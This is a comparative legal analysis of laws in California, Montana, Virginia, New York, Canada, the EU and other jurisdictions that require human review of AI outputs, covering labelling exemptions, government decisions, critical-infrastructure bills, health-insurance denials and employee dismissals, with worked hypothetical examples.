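Suppose a clinic in California sends 100 AI-drafted messages about test results every day. Printing the disclaimer takes no staff time, but the contact instructions prompt five patients to ring for four minutes each, so labelling takes 20 minutes of staff time a day. A nurse could skim each message for six seconds instead, which would take ten minutes and avoid the calls, but spending two minutes checking each message against the patient's file would take more than three hours.

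The numbers are made up, but the order they produce is plausible. On cost alone, the clinic would choose skimming first, labelling second and careful review last, which is bad for the patient. If fewer patients rang, labelling would become the cheapest option, and this law would give the clinic no reason to read anything. The exemption rewards careful review only if someone can tell it apart from a skim, or if the clinic already has another reason to be careful.

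If the reviewer only skims an AI-written message, the missing label also misleads patients. A patient who knows California's rule will assume that a person wrote the unlabelled message or checked it properly, and may trust it more than if the state had no rule.

Montana's law offers the least protection against cursory review. The reviewer must have training and the power to reject the material, but the disclosure section does not define "reviewed", require a record or set a penalty. An agency can therefore argue that it complied even if a qualified official only glanced at a notice.

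The reviewer risks more under California's law. Its phrase "read and reviewed" suggests that the reviewer must do more than read the message, and physicians who violate the law are subject to their licensing board's jurisdiction. Facilities may face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). A doctor must also meet the ordinary standard of care, and skimming past a wrong dose could breach that standard whether or not the missing disclaimer is a violation. Violations are hard to detect because the law doesn't require a record of who read a message or for how long, and a patient who receives a message without a disclaimer has little reason to suspect that AI wrote it.

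The EU has the clearest written answer. In its guidelines, the European Commission expressly rejects "cursory editorial approval", such as when a second AI system edits articles and a person checks only the grammar. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, and fines can reach €15 million or, for a larger company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more. However, the CJEU may interpret the legal provision differently from the Commission.

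Proving that a review took place can also be a problem. According to the European Commission, about 190 companies and organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice on labelling by the end of July 2026. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply. They need a review policy, staff to carry it out and a named person or body with editorial responsibility, but they do not have to document each review. An authority investigating an old article might therefore find a sound policy but no record of the review, and the editor might not remember the text. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how national authorities assess compliance.

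Texas avoids the problem by requiring disclosure even when a person has reviewed the output, though its rule applies to interactive systems and would not cover the clinic's letters if they were simply AI-drafted text. A legislature could do the same for written material by requiring a label in every case and letting the publisher add who checked the text. The clinic's letter might then read "drafted by AI, checked by" followed by the nurse's name. Skimming the letter would no longer remove the label, and the nurse would have a reason to read it properly before putting a name to it. However, labels would appear on a great deal of sound, well-checked writing, and readers might stop noticing them.

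## Review before a government decision takes effect

Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025) requires review when a Montana agency's AI system recommends or decides something that could affect a person's rights. The duty is not limited to one field, such as policing or benefits, and labelling an AI output does not excuse an agency from it.

### Montana's one-sentence rule

Montana's rule covers a "recommendation or decision," so it includes advice from an AI system, which a rule limited to decisions made "solely" by AI would miss. However, the Montana Legislature defined AI systems to include only those based on machine learning, so the rule does not cover a benefits calculator that applies a fixed formula, even if the formula is wrong.

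The system must produce its output "for a government entity or state officer". That may exclude the bridge contractor's own tool. But if the contractor sends the proposed payment cut to the agency for approval, the subcontractor has a better argument that the output was for the agency.

"Could impact" covers both favourable and unfavourable effects that a recommendation might have on a person's rights, duties, or privileges and immunities. A recommendation to grant a quarry permit affects the applicant's rights and perhaps the neighbours', so an official has to review approvals as well as refusals.

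The output must also be "subject to rejection or modification" by the reviewer, who is the same trained "human in an appropriate responsible position" as in the disclosure rule. That definition doesn't quite fit this requirement, because the power to reject "the particular use" of an AI system could belong to someone who can switch the tool off rather than someone who handles the case. The required training covers AI but not the subject of the decision, such as bridges or child welfare. One reviewer is enough, whereas the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches.

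The sentence doesn't specify when the review must happen. Suppose the bridge is in Montana and the agency runs its own payment tool. On Monday the tool recommends withholding $40,000 from the contractor, and the accounts system withholds it automatically. On Thursday an engineer checks the site records and releases the money. The agency could argue that it complied because a person reviewed the output and had the power to reverse it. The contractor would answer that nobody can reject a recommendation once the agency has acted on it.

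The contractor has the better argument about recommendations. Its argument is weaker for decisions, because officials often modify decisions later, and the statute applies the same requirement to both. The same law's disclosure section requires an agency to finish the review before publishing without a label, but the review section does not tie review to any event. Montana therefore requires review of every covered output, even if nobody complains, but only implies that the review must happen before the output takes effect.

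The rule also does not specify how much work the reviewer must do, what record must be kept or what happens if nobody reviews the output. A person who lost a licence because of an unreviewed output would have to challenge the decision under the general law on agency decisions. They would first have to discover that AI was involved, but Montana's disclosure duties cover published material and public interfaces, not an agency's internal recommendations.

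### Virginia: a named decision-maker

Virginia's criminal-justice law covers far fewer decisions, but under it a risk score cannot take effect until a person acts. The Code of Virginia's *Section 19.2-11.14* (2025) requires the officer charged with a decision to make it. The law has applied since 1 July 2025, according to *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), an article in the court reporters' magazine The JCR.

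The stricter draft before the Virginia General Assembly would have required review and approval even of recommendations that only informed a final decision, and it called for the oversight to be documented. The JCR reports that the governor returned the bill to legislators and recommended requiring human oversight. The enacted text requires a human decision-maker to be involved, replacing an earlier version's ban on relying solely on a tool's output.

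That change probably weakened the rule. A judge who reads a risk score, ignores the rest of the file and imposes the sentence the score suggests would have broken the "solely" version. She would comply with the enacted version because she was involved and made the decision herself.

The statute also helps defendants by leaving any use of a tool's recommendation open to whatever challenge or objection the law permits. A defence lawyer can attack the score before the judge rules, and has a stronger motive to find a mistake than an official who reviews scores all day. But the section doesn't require anyone to tell the lawyer that a score exists.

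### New York: enacted twice, repealed twice

New York enacted a much fuller human-review requirement in December 2024, in the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act (LOADinG Act), but removed it before it bound anyone. The requirement would have barred state agencies from using an automated system to deliver public assistance, or in any function that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare, unless the system was under "continued and operational meaningful human review". The removed provisions appear as struck-out text in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 822* (2025).

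The reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use, and have authority to approve, deny or modify its recommendations. The ban applied to anyone acting on an agency's behalf, which might have included a contractor running a tool on a public project. Agencies also could not buy a system for these functions unless it was under the same kind of review. The act described review of a decision-making process, but it did not clearly require someone to review each file before the result took effect.

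The governor signed the amendments on 14 February 2025, according to *New York LOADinG Act Amended* in the privacy-law newsletter Byte Back. The amendments removed the human-review duty and the impact assessments. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* reports that the sponsor's memorandum described some of the original provisions as unnecessarily burdensome. The think tank opposes the act's job protections, but its account of the four enactments is consistent with the bills.

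A second law in December 2025 brought human review back in a weaker form and extended it to counties, cities and school districts. The New York State Assembly's *A. 8295-D* (2025) required an agency to carry out an impact assessment at least every two years, signed by someone responsible for meaningful human review. The law implied that human review would happen but did not plainly require it. Its assessment section referred to tools "permitted under" an earlier section with such review, but that earlier section only told agencies to publish a list of their tools.

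Two months later the legislature repealed that too, through the New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026). The LOADinG Act now requires no human review of AI recommendations. It requires lists of the automated tools that public employers use in employment decisions, a public inventory of the state's AI systems, and protections for public employees' jobs.

The act's job protections keep some people in the process as a side effect. Until 1 July 2028, when the provision expires, an agency may not give an AI system duties that its employees currently perform. A caseworker who decides benefit claims would therefore keep that duty. However, the act does not require her to check an AI recommendation before following it, and it does not give the applicant a right to complain if she doesn't.

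New York also has an executive policy, New York State ITS's *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). *Catching the AI Wave NYS Resources* (2024), a summary from the association of state environmental agencies (ECOS), reports that the policy forbids automated systems that make final decisions. This is closer to a prohibition than anything left in the act. But according to the Manhattan Institute, the state comptroller found in April 2025 that New York had no process for monitoring whether agencies followed the policy's human-oversight requirements.

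### Canada's four impact levels

Under Canada's federal policy, the human role in an automated decision depends on the decision's likely impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into production. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The resulting score determines the system's impact level, from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact).

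A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. Green found the same rule in the 2021 version. The directive as a whole applies much more broadly. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, even if an officer makes the final decision. Clients can be businesses as well as individuals, so a company could benefit from safeguards that the GDPR reserves for people.

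The levels help limit the cost of a wide trigger. A department has to assess a tool that sorts routine applications, but it doesn't have to pay an officer to decide each one. The weakness is that the senior official responsible for the programme also completes the assessment. That official may want the tool running quickly, and a lower score removes the need for a human decision.

California's experience suggests that self-assessment can be unreliable. Its technology department asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said no. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 833* (2025), found this hard to reconcile with the broad and growing use of AI in state agencies. Canada has two checks that make a similar result less likely. Departments must publish their assessments, and systems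 at level 2 or above need peer review by outside or internal experts, under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

An officer who makes the final decision can still follow the system's recommendation every time. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document each time a person overrode the system and use those records to find problems. A department with such records could notice that its officers had overridden none of the last 10,000 recommendations and ask why. The proposals also called for training every employee who used a system or made decisions with it.

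The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing and monitoring and more accountability for senior officials among the changes. The directive remains an internal instrument. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department or official who ignores it, but the directive does not itself entitle an applicant to damages or cancel a decision that breaches it.

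### The US federal rule for "high-impact" AI

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on civil liberties, access to government services, health and critical infrastructure. A system can meet this test even when an official formally makes the decision, because its score can still be a principal basis for that decision.

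Agencies must, at a minimum, test these systems before using them, assess their likely impact, monitor their performance, train the people who operate them, and seek feedback from users and the public. They must also provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision must get timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

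Together, these duties amount to system oversight with review on request. The memorandum doesn't require an official to approve every recommendation before it takes effect. An agency might still decide that suitable oversight includes prior approval, for example when an AI system proposes opening a dam's floodgates. Each agency makes this judgement itself, so two agencies with similar tools could reach different answers.

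An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies report waivers to OMB and publish summaries. The first ground makes sense where waiting for human review could cause an injury. The second is easier to apply too broadly, because a busy agency can describe almost any slow procedure as an obstacle.

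Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. According to the Manhattan Institute, federal agencies disclosed roughly 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. That figure includes harmless uses as well as high-impact ones, so it doesn't measure how many systems had proper oversight by the deadline. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers AI that agencies buy.

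### California's attempt to require approval before execution

California considered a stricter rule in Senate Bill 833, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The bill would have applied to state agencies that operate or control critical infrastructure, such as transport, energy, water and emergency services. It would have required people to monitor each AI system in real time, and to review and approve "any plan or action" the system proposed before the system carried it out.

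This requirement would have mattered mainly after the bridge opened. If the agency's AI system proposed closing a lane because a sensor had detected unusual movement, an employee would have had to approve the closure first. The requirement probably would not have covered the contractor's scheduling tool during construction, since the contractor is not a state agency and the tool doesn't operate the bridge.

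SB 833 specified several things that Montana's law did not. It required human review and approval before an action was carried out. Each agency had to designate at least one employee to run the oversight and complete annual training. That employee would also assess the system every year, including its potential to cause mass casualties or more than $500,000 in property damage. The state's technology department would receive a summary of the assessment, which would be exempt from disclosure under the state's public-records law.

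The bill also let an agency review the system's actions periodically, instead of approving them in advance, if the oversight employee determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended this as necessary flexibility. The exception makes sense for traffic signals, which California already adjusts with AI in some pilot corridors, because nobody could usefully approve each timing change. But the bill didn't define substantial disruption, and the employee worked for the agency that wanted the system to run smoothly, so prior approval could legally have become rare.

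The bill passed the Senate 37–0 and an Assembly committee 15–0. The industry's main objection was to a duty to report incidents, and it seemed to disappear when McNerney removed that duty. On 20 August 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file, where it holds bills with significant costs. The committee postponed a hearing on 29 August, and LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) lists no action after that.

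In February 2026, McNerney introduced SB 1011, which covered electricity and gas utilities. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) described it as a second attempt after SB 833 failed. As introduced, SB 1011 lacked SB 833's exception for disruption, and the Senate amended the bill heavily.

| | SB 833, July 2025 | SB 1011 as introduced | SB 1011 after amendment, May 2026 |
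|---|---|---|---|
| Who it bound | State agencies running critical infrastructure | Electricity and gas utilities | Electricity and gas utilities |
| What needed human approval | Any plan or action the AI proposed | Every output of a high-risk system | High-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally important AI |
| Who approved | A person, under a mechanism run by trained staff | A person, or a licensed engineer for engineering decisions | Left to the utilities regulator |
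| Room for fast systems | Periodic review if prior approval was substantially disruptive | None for automatic safety equipment | Left to the utilities regulator |
| Timetable | From 1 July 2026 | 18 months of supervised testing before use | Standards by 1 January 2028 |

SB 1011 also failed. It passed three Senate committees, but on 28 May 2026 the Senate moved it to the inactive file at McNerney's own request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The full Senate never voted on it. California's two-year legislative session has since ended, so reviving either proposal would require a new bill.

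### Speed, cost and the sponsor's reply

The best objection to SB 1011 concerned equipment that has to act faster than a person can. An automatic recloser on a power line detects a fault, cuts the power, and restores it if the fault was temporary. An automatic valve can shut off gas when a sensor detects an earthquake. The original bill's broad definition of high-risk systems would have covered both, along with the systems utilities use to monitor the grid. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications warned in its analysis of the bill, *SB 1011* (2026), that requiring approval for every output might prevent utilities from using equipment meant to reduce injuries and fires.

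Prior review is safest when it is safe to delay the action. Waiting a day for approval of the bridge's new work sequence only delays the project. But if an operator takes five minutes to approve closing a valve after an earthquake, gas may escape the whole time. In such emergencies, a better rule might let a machine take the protective step at once and require approval to reverse it. A utility could then cut power automatically but require a person's approval to restore it, though customers would have longer outages after harmless faults.

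A high volume of proposals causes a similar problem. Suppose a control room receives 300 AI proposals in an eight-hour shift. One operator approving them all would have 96 seconds for each, with no breaks and no other work. The operator would probably start accepting routine-looking proposals without checking them, and a dangerous one might look routine. Hiring three more operators would allow more than six minutes per proposal but would raise staffing costs.

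The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that the bill could cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards on six staff, training and monitoring software. Much of this was uncertain. The state's fire agency said it already had people overseeing its AI tools but could not estimate what that cost, so some of the total may have been money agencies were already spending.

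Public utilities made the cost argument against SB 1011 more strongly. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill's requirements a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems. That was plausible for the original text, which prohibited high-risk systems from acting independently and required 18 months of testing, which on one reading applied even to equipment already in use. It is much less convincing for the amended bill. The California Senate's appropriations committee estimated that the amended version would cost the regulator in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The estimate excluded what utilities would spend on reviewers.

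McNerney replied that operating without human review would be worse, because AI systems make mistakes and an unchecked mistake in the power grid could cause equipment failures, widespread outages or deaths. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported SB 833, argued that a single serious incident could cost the state far more than the oversight would. That may be right, but it depends on how often a reviewer would catch the mistake in time, and neither McNerney nor his supporters offered an estimate.

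He changed the bill to answer the objection about speed. The version in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) covered AI models instead of all automated decision systems, and required the utilities regulator to decide where human review belonged. The analysis suggested that the regulator might have to decide this case by case. The regulator could then treat a tool that operates a shut-off valve differently from one that redraws the map of gas pipes. A wrong entry on the map can wait for an engineer, but may be dangerous if nobody notices it.

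The California Chamber of Commerce argued that even the new definition would probably cover decades-old control systems, and other critics doubted that the regulator had the expertise to judge AI models. Southern California's public power authority objected that local utilities would have to write a policy even if they used no AI. This last objection is fair but easy to fix. The definition is harder to fix because the bill covered any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and engineers could argue at length about whether an old grid controller does that.

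## Review before an insurer or employer acts

California's utilities argued that nobody could approve every output of an automated system. State health-insurance laws mostly avoid that problem by letting software approve a patient's operation but requiring a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse it. California has also passed a law requiring employers to have a person check some dismissals, but that person needs no qualification.

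### From treatment request to denial

American health insurers often pay for expensive treatment only if they have approved it in advance, a process called prior authorisation. They usually consider whether the treatment is medically necessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 1120* (2024), governs how they decide this.

Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to approve an operation on a patient's spine. The insurer's criteria call for six weeks of physiotherapy first, and the patient has had four. The request then goes through these steps:

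1. The surgeon submits the request. The insurer may ask only for the medical information it reasonably needs.
2. Software compares the request with the criteria. It must use the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group of patients.
3. If the insurer wants to approve the operation, an employee without a medical licence can do so.
4. If the software recommends refusal, the file goes to a licensed physician, or to another licensed health professional who is competent to judge the clinical issues. That clinician must consider the surgeon's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances.
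5. The insurer must decide within five business days of receiving the information, or within 72 hours if her health is in serious and imminent danger. It tells the surgeon within 24 hours of the decision and writes to the patient within two business days if it refuses.

The fourth step could change the result. If the surgeon has written that the patient is losing feeling in her leg, a competent clinician should see that two more weeks of physiotherapy might be dangerous, regardless of the criteria.

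California's SB 1120 forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, so there is no denial until a clinician makes one. California also requires the refusal letter to explain the clinical reasons, and the doctor who requested the care must receive the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Because the doctor can call, that professional has some reason to read the file. Montana's rule for government bodies only implies that review comes first.

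Software may probably approve requests on its own, though the wording leaves slight doubt. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, which could include a decision to approve. But that sentence refers back to a provision that restricts only denials and modifications, and another provision lets the insurer's ordinary staff approve requests.

SB 1120 also requires a clinician's review only when the decision involves medical judgement. If the software refuses the operation because the patient's policy has lapsed, the law does not require a doctor to look at the file.

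### What the newer state laws add

Much of this law predates AI legislation. Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026) lists laws in Missouri (1997), Oregon (2015) and Kentucky (2019) that require a clinician to be involved in refusals but don't mention AI. Insurers in those states were therefore already barred from letting software refuse treatment on its own. The newer laws mainly add rules about what evidence the software uses and who is told that the insurer used it.

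Seven states passed such laws in 2026, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an overview by the health-insurance events company RISE Health. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law, which concerns insurers that pay a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed, takes effect a year later.

| | Who decides a refusal | Automatic approval | Individual evidence | Disclosure |
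|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or competent licensed professional | Probably allowed | Clinician considers the treating provider's recommendation, history and circumstances | AI use in written policies, available on request; responsible clinician's name to the treating provider |
| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed physician or health professional | Expressly allowed | Same as California | Reviewer's credentials to the patient and provider; share of AI-aided denials to the regulator |
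| Alabama SB 63 | Licensed physician or competent health professional | Not restricted | Insurer bases AI-assisted decisions on history, circumstances and records | AI use in the insurer's policies; yearly certificate to the regulator |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | Licensed or regulated professional reviews and approves the denial | Expressly allowed | Software uses individual data; someone reviews the policy's terms | AI's role and the review process to state agencies |
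| Georgia SB 444 | Human review agent, with a clinical peer participating | Not restricted | None specified | None |

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) sets a stricter standard for denying care than for delaying or modifying it. Only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, but for delays and modifications the act requires only that AI not be the "sole means". An insurer that approves a cheaper operation instead of the one requested might therefore need less human review than one that refuses outright. The duty to disclose the reviewer's credentials also applies only to denials, as National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) points out. The disclosed credentials are those of whoever had "clinical oversight" of the determination, possibly a medical director who never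 opened the file.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) bars software from issuing a refusal "until" a human review agent has conducted a review in which a clinical peer "participates". An earlier draft only barred AI from being the "sole basis" of a refusal. The new wording guarantees that a clinician takes part before the patient is told of a refusal, but it does not require the clinician to make the decision. RISE Health describes the law as requiring a clinician's approval, which goes slightly further than the text. An older Georgia law on Holland & Knight's list may fill the gap, since it already requires a clinical peer to assess whether a refusal is appropriate.

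The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) is clearer, because the clinician must review and approve the denial itself. It also requires the AI system to produce and keep audit logs. Colorado's regulators will be able to compare the process an insurer described to them with its records. However, the law protects patients only against denials, not delays.

The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) lets AI do the initial review but not serve as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request. National Law Review reports that in Iowa a qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make the denial, and that Utah requires whoever refuses care to exercise independent medical judgement. Texas has had a stricter rule since September 2025. According to Holland & Knight, it prohibits reviewers from using an automated system even "in part" to refuse a request, so a doctor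 who adopts the software's conclusion may put the insurer in breach.

Since June 2026, Maryland has required insurers to report their refusals each quarter and state whether AI was involved, according to Holland & Knight. If refusals for a type of service grow by 10% in a year, the insurer must explain why. These reports could reveal increases that reviewers of individual cases would miss. For example, a clinician who reviews back-surgery requests one at a time may find each refusal defensible and never notice that new software has doubled the number of refusals.

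### Alabama's attestation clause

The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires that a clinician "always" make the determination to deny, delay or modify care, and that the clinician be competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's circumstances. This requirement appears as strict as California's, but a later clause provides that an attestation by the insurer's representative "shall" satisfy it and the act's other requirements. The representative may reasonably rely on the company's policies, procedures and outside vendors when attesting.

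Under a literal reading of the act, an insurer could meet its duty to have a clinician decide the spinal case by signing a general statement that clinicians decide such cases. But that can't be the act's whole effect, since it also lets the insurance department investigate refusals that ignored a patient's history. The department's best argument rests on the word "reasonable", because an insurer that knew its vendor was sending out unread denials could hardly rely on the vendor's assurances. However, the department would have to prove what the insurer knew, which is harder than checking whether a doctor had opened the file.

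The version that passed the Alabama Senate had no such clause. The House amended the bill on 8 April 2026 and the Senate agreed the same day. Lawmakers also narrowed the disclosure requirement. The bill introduced that January would have required that patients be told AI was used in coverage decisions, but the final act requires a statement only in the insurer's policies and procedures. Holland & Knight's tracker still lists disclosure to patients. An insurer can be fined up to $5,000 only for repeat violations that amount to a general practice, in which case the department may also suspend its licence.

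### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage is the version that private insurers run. State insurance laws generally don't reach these plans. RISE Health reports that federal rules in force since 2024 require the plans to judge medical necessity on each patient's circumstances instead of an algorithm's result for a population, and to have a clinician review denials. The agency that oversees the plans declined to adopt further AI safeguards in its rule for 2026.

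A 70-year-old on such a plan in Seattle therefore gets a clinician's review, but Washington's act doesn't entitle her to learn the clinician's specialty. RISE Health's claim that the federal agency "wrote the template" for the states is fair for the preference for data about the individual over group data, but Missouri required clinicians to evaluate refusals decades earlier.

### Cost, delay and the case for a clinician

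Allowing software to approve requests automatically makes prior review more affordable for insurers, who may object that clinicians are slow and expensive. In a hypothetical case, an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day, software approves 850 of them, and a clinician needs ten minutes to review a request. Reviewing the 150 possible refusals takes 25 hours of clinicians' time a day, while reviewing every request would take about 167. The insurer also has a reason to improve its software, because a clinician must spend ten minutes on every sound request that the software fails to approve.

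Under this arrangement, nobody has to check approvals. A mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money, and the insurer can protect its own finances. But a patient could also undergo an operation she did not need, and her own surgeon is the safeguard against that.

Senator Becker's office, in its case for SB 1120, argued that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history". That is a weak argument for a human reviewer in 2026, because software can read all 400 pages of a record and a doctor with ten minutes cannot. Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) quotes the law's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, as saying that only physicians should deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, though her law also lets other licensed professionals deny it. Her underlying point about accountability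 is still stronger than Becker's point about knowledge, because a clinician has a licence to lose and a patient or surgeon can ask a named person to defend the decision. Washington's legislature passed the final bill 49–0 and 94–0.

How well a requirement for a licensed reviewer protects patients depends on how the insurer organises the work. None of the statutes in the table sets a minimum time for reading a file, and patients have sued insurers over very fast denials.

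### California's rule for discipline and dismissal

SB 947, which became Chapter 859 of California's laws on 30 September 2026, applies to employers from 1 July 2027. The final text in CalMatters' bill database (*SB 947*, 2026) covers public and private employers of any size. Its definition of an automated decision system includes statistical models and data analytics, so a scoring tool can be covered even if it uses no machine learning. The human check applies only to discipline and dismissal, so it does not protect rejected job applicants.

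An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output for the decision if nobody can corroborate it or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

That last rule gives the reviewer more power than the term "a human" suggests. The act does not require the reviewer to have training, seniority or authority to overrule a manager, but an adverse finding makes it illegal to use the output. The manager could still dismiss the employee, but only for reasons that do not rely on the score.

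When announcing the decision, the employer must give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. The notice must also name someone to contact. These statements must be true when the employer makes them, so a person must check the output before the dismissal. The employee may ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. Unlike Colorado's law on automated decisions, the act gives no right to have a person reconsider the outcome.

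Violations carry a civil penalty of $500 each. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the act, and a court can issue an injunction and award damages. Once the Commissioner or prosecutor shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This provision is valuable because only the employer knows how much the score counted. It seems to contain a drafting slip, because the burden shifts on proof of a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the employer's duties concern discipline and termination. A court would probably read the provision to include terminations, since the end of the same sentence mentions them.

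Unionised workplaces can opt out if their collective agreement waives the act explicitly, sets wages and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. The act also exempts systems that employers need in order to comply with federal law or contracts on aircraft development, defence, national security or space.

### How an investigation became corroboration

Senator McNerney, who also wrote the two failed infrastructure bills, first tried to regulate workplace systems with SB 7 in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. In his veto message, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers. But he objected to the bill's "unfocused notification requirements" for employers using even innocuous tools, and to its restriction on using customer ratings.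 The veto was final by 2 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB7*.

By then, McNerney had introduced SB 947, on 2 February (LegiScan, *CA SB947*, 2026). He dropped employers' duty to warn workers before using a system, according to the employment-law firm Fisher Phillips (*California bills would require human review of AI firings*, 2026). Even so, the early drafts required a reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information whenever a system's output assisted a decision to discipline or dismiss a worker.

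By the Assembly committee's hearing on 23 June, legislators had narrowed the trigger from output that assists a decision to output on which the employer primarily relies. They had also removed workers' right to sue for themselves. The independent investigation was still in the bill, but legislators removed it before the bill went to the governor in early September. In the same period they removed a ban on employment decisions that use systems to predict workers' behaviour, and a right to a copy of the previous 12 months' data.

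Those late amendments also changed "worker" to "employee" and deleted most references to "deactivation", the term app companies use for closing a driver's account. The earlier drafts had expressly covered independent contractors. Drivers who work as contractors have probably lost the protection, although the Dutch regulator's fine against Uber concerned deactivated drivers. Uber and Lyft were both listed as opponents.

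That list also included the Associated General Contractors of California, whose members would have to follow the act on building sites. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the June version regulated low-risk tools, would raise costs and expose small firms to expensive litigation over any mistake. The coalition accepted the concern about people losing their jobs solely because of automated tools, but said the bill was not tailored to that concern.

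McNerney replied that the bill did not ban these systems and only kept people in charge of critical decisions, so that "robo bosses" would not run California's businesses. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026) lists the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's sponsor. Supporters, led by the federation, cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. The survey came from the company ResumeBuilder, and it would be unwise to treat its percentages as a measure of the whole economy.

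The employers' complaint about the first draft was fair, since it would have required a formal investigation even when a supervisor only glanced at a productivity chart before giving a written warning. The complaint is much weaker against a bill limited to decisions that rest mainly on a machine's output. Interviewing two people before dismissing someone on that basis does not seem a great burden, and the legislature could have limited the bill to such decisions without also reducing the review it required.

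### Can the same data expose the mistake?

The law firm CDF Labor Law reported in September, in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), that a reviewer may corroborate the decision from the data used to produce the output. The final text of the statute confirms this, allowing the reviewer to use that data "or" other relevant information, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. CDF also says that a manager will need to review those other records, which may be wise advice, but the statute does not require it.

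Suppose a system recommends dismissing a welder on the bridge for arriving late nine times. The welder was on time every day, but the gate scanner's clock ran 20 minutes fast. The reviewer opens the scanner log, counts nine arrivals after seven o'clock and confirms the recommendation. Her review meets the act's requirements but doesn't catch the clock error.

In her check, she would notice if the system had counted another welder's arrivals or treated approved leave as lateness, provided the log showed the name or the leave. She might also suspect the clock if the whole crew seemed to be late on the same mornings. But one worker's log can't reveal a fault that affects every entry in it. The foreman's diary or a two-minute conversation with the welder could reveal such a fault.

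The outcome of a review also depends on whether the reviewer checks the original record. The Assembly committee describes a delivery company whose AI cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. The list of recorded incidents would appear to confirm the penalties, and a reviewer would have to watch the footage to see the other car. SB 947 would allow the reviewer to use the footage, because the system used it to produce the output, but the bill does not clearly require anyone to look beyond the list.

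The welder may find the error himself if the description of his data includes the arrival times, but he will get that description only after he has lost his job and only if he asks.

### A clinician who decides, a reviewer who corroborates

Both Californian laws put a person between the software's output and the harm, but they give that person different work.

| | SB 1120: refusing treatment | SB 947: dismissing an employee |
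|---|---|---|
| Who | Licensed clinician competent in the issue | Any person the employer directs |
| Task | Decide whether the treatment is necessary | Corroborate the employer's decision |
| Required evidence | Treating provider's recommendation, history, circumstances | The system's own data, or something else |
| If the reviewer disagrees | No refusal on medical grounds | Employer may not use the output |
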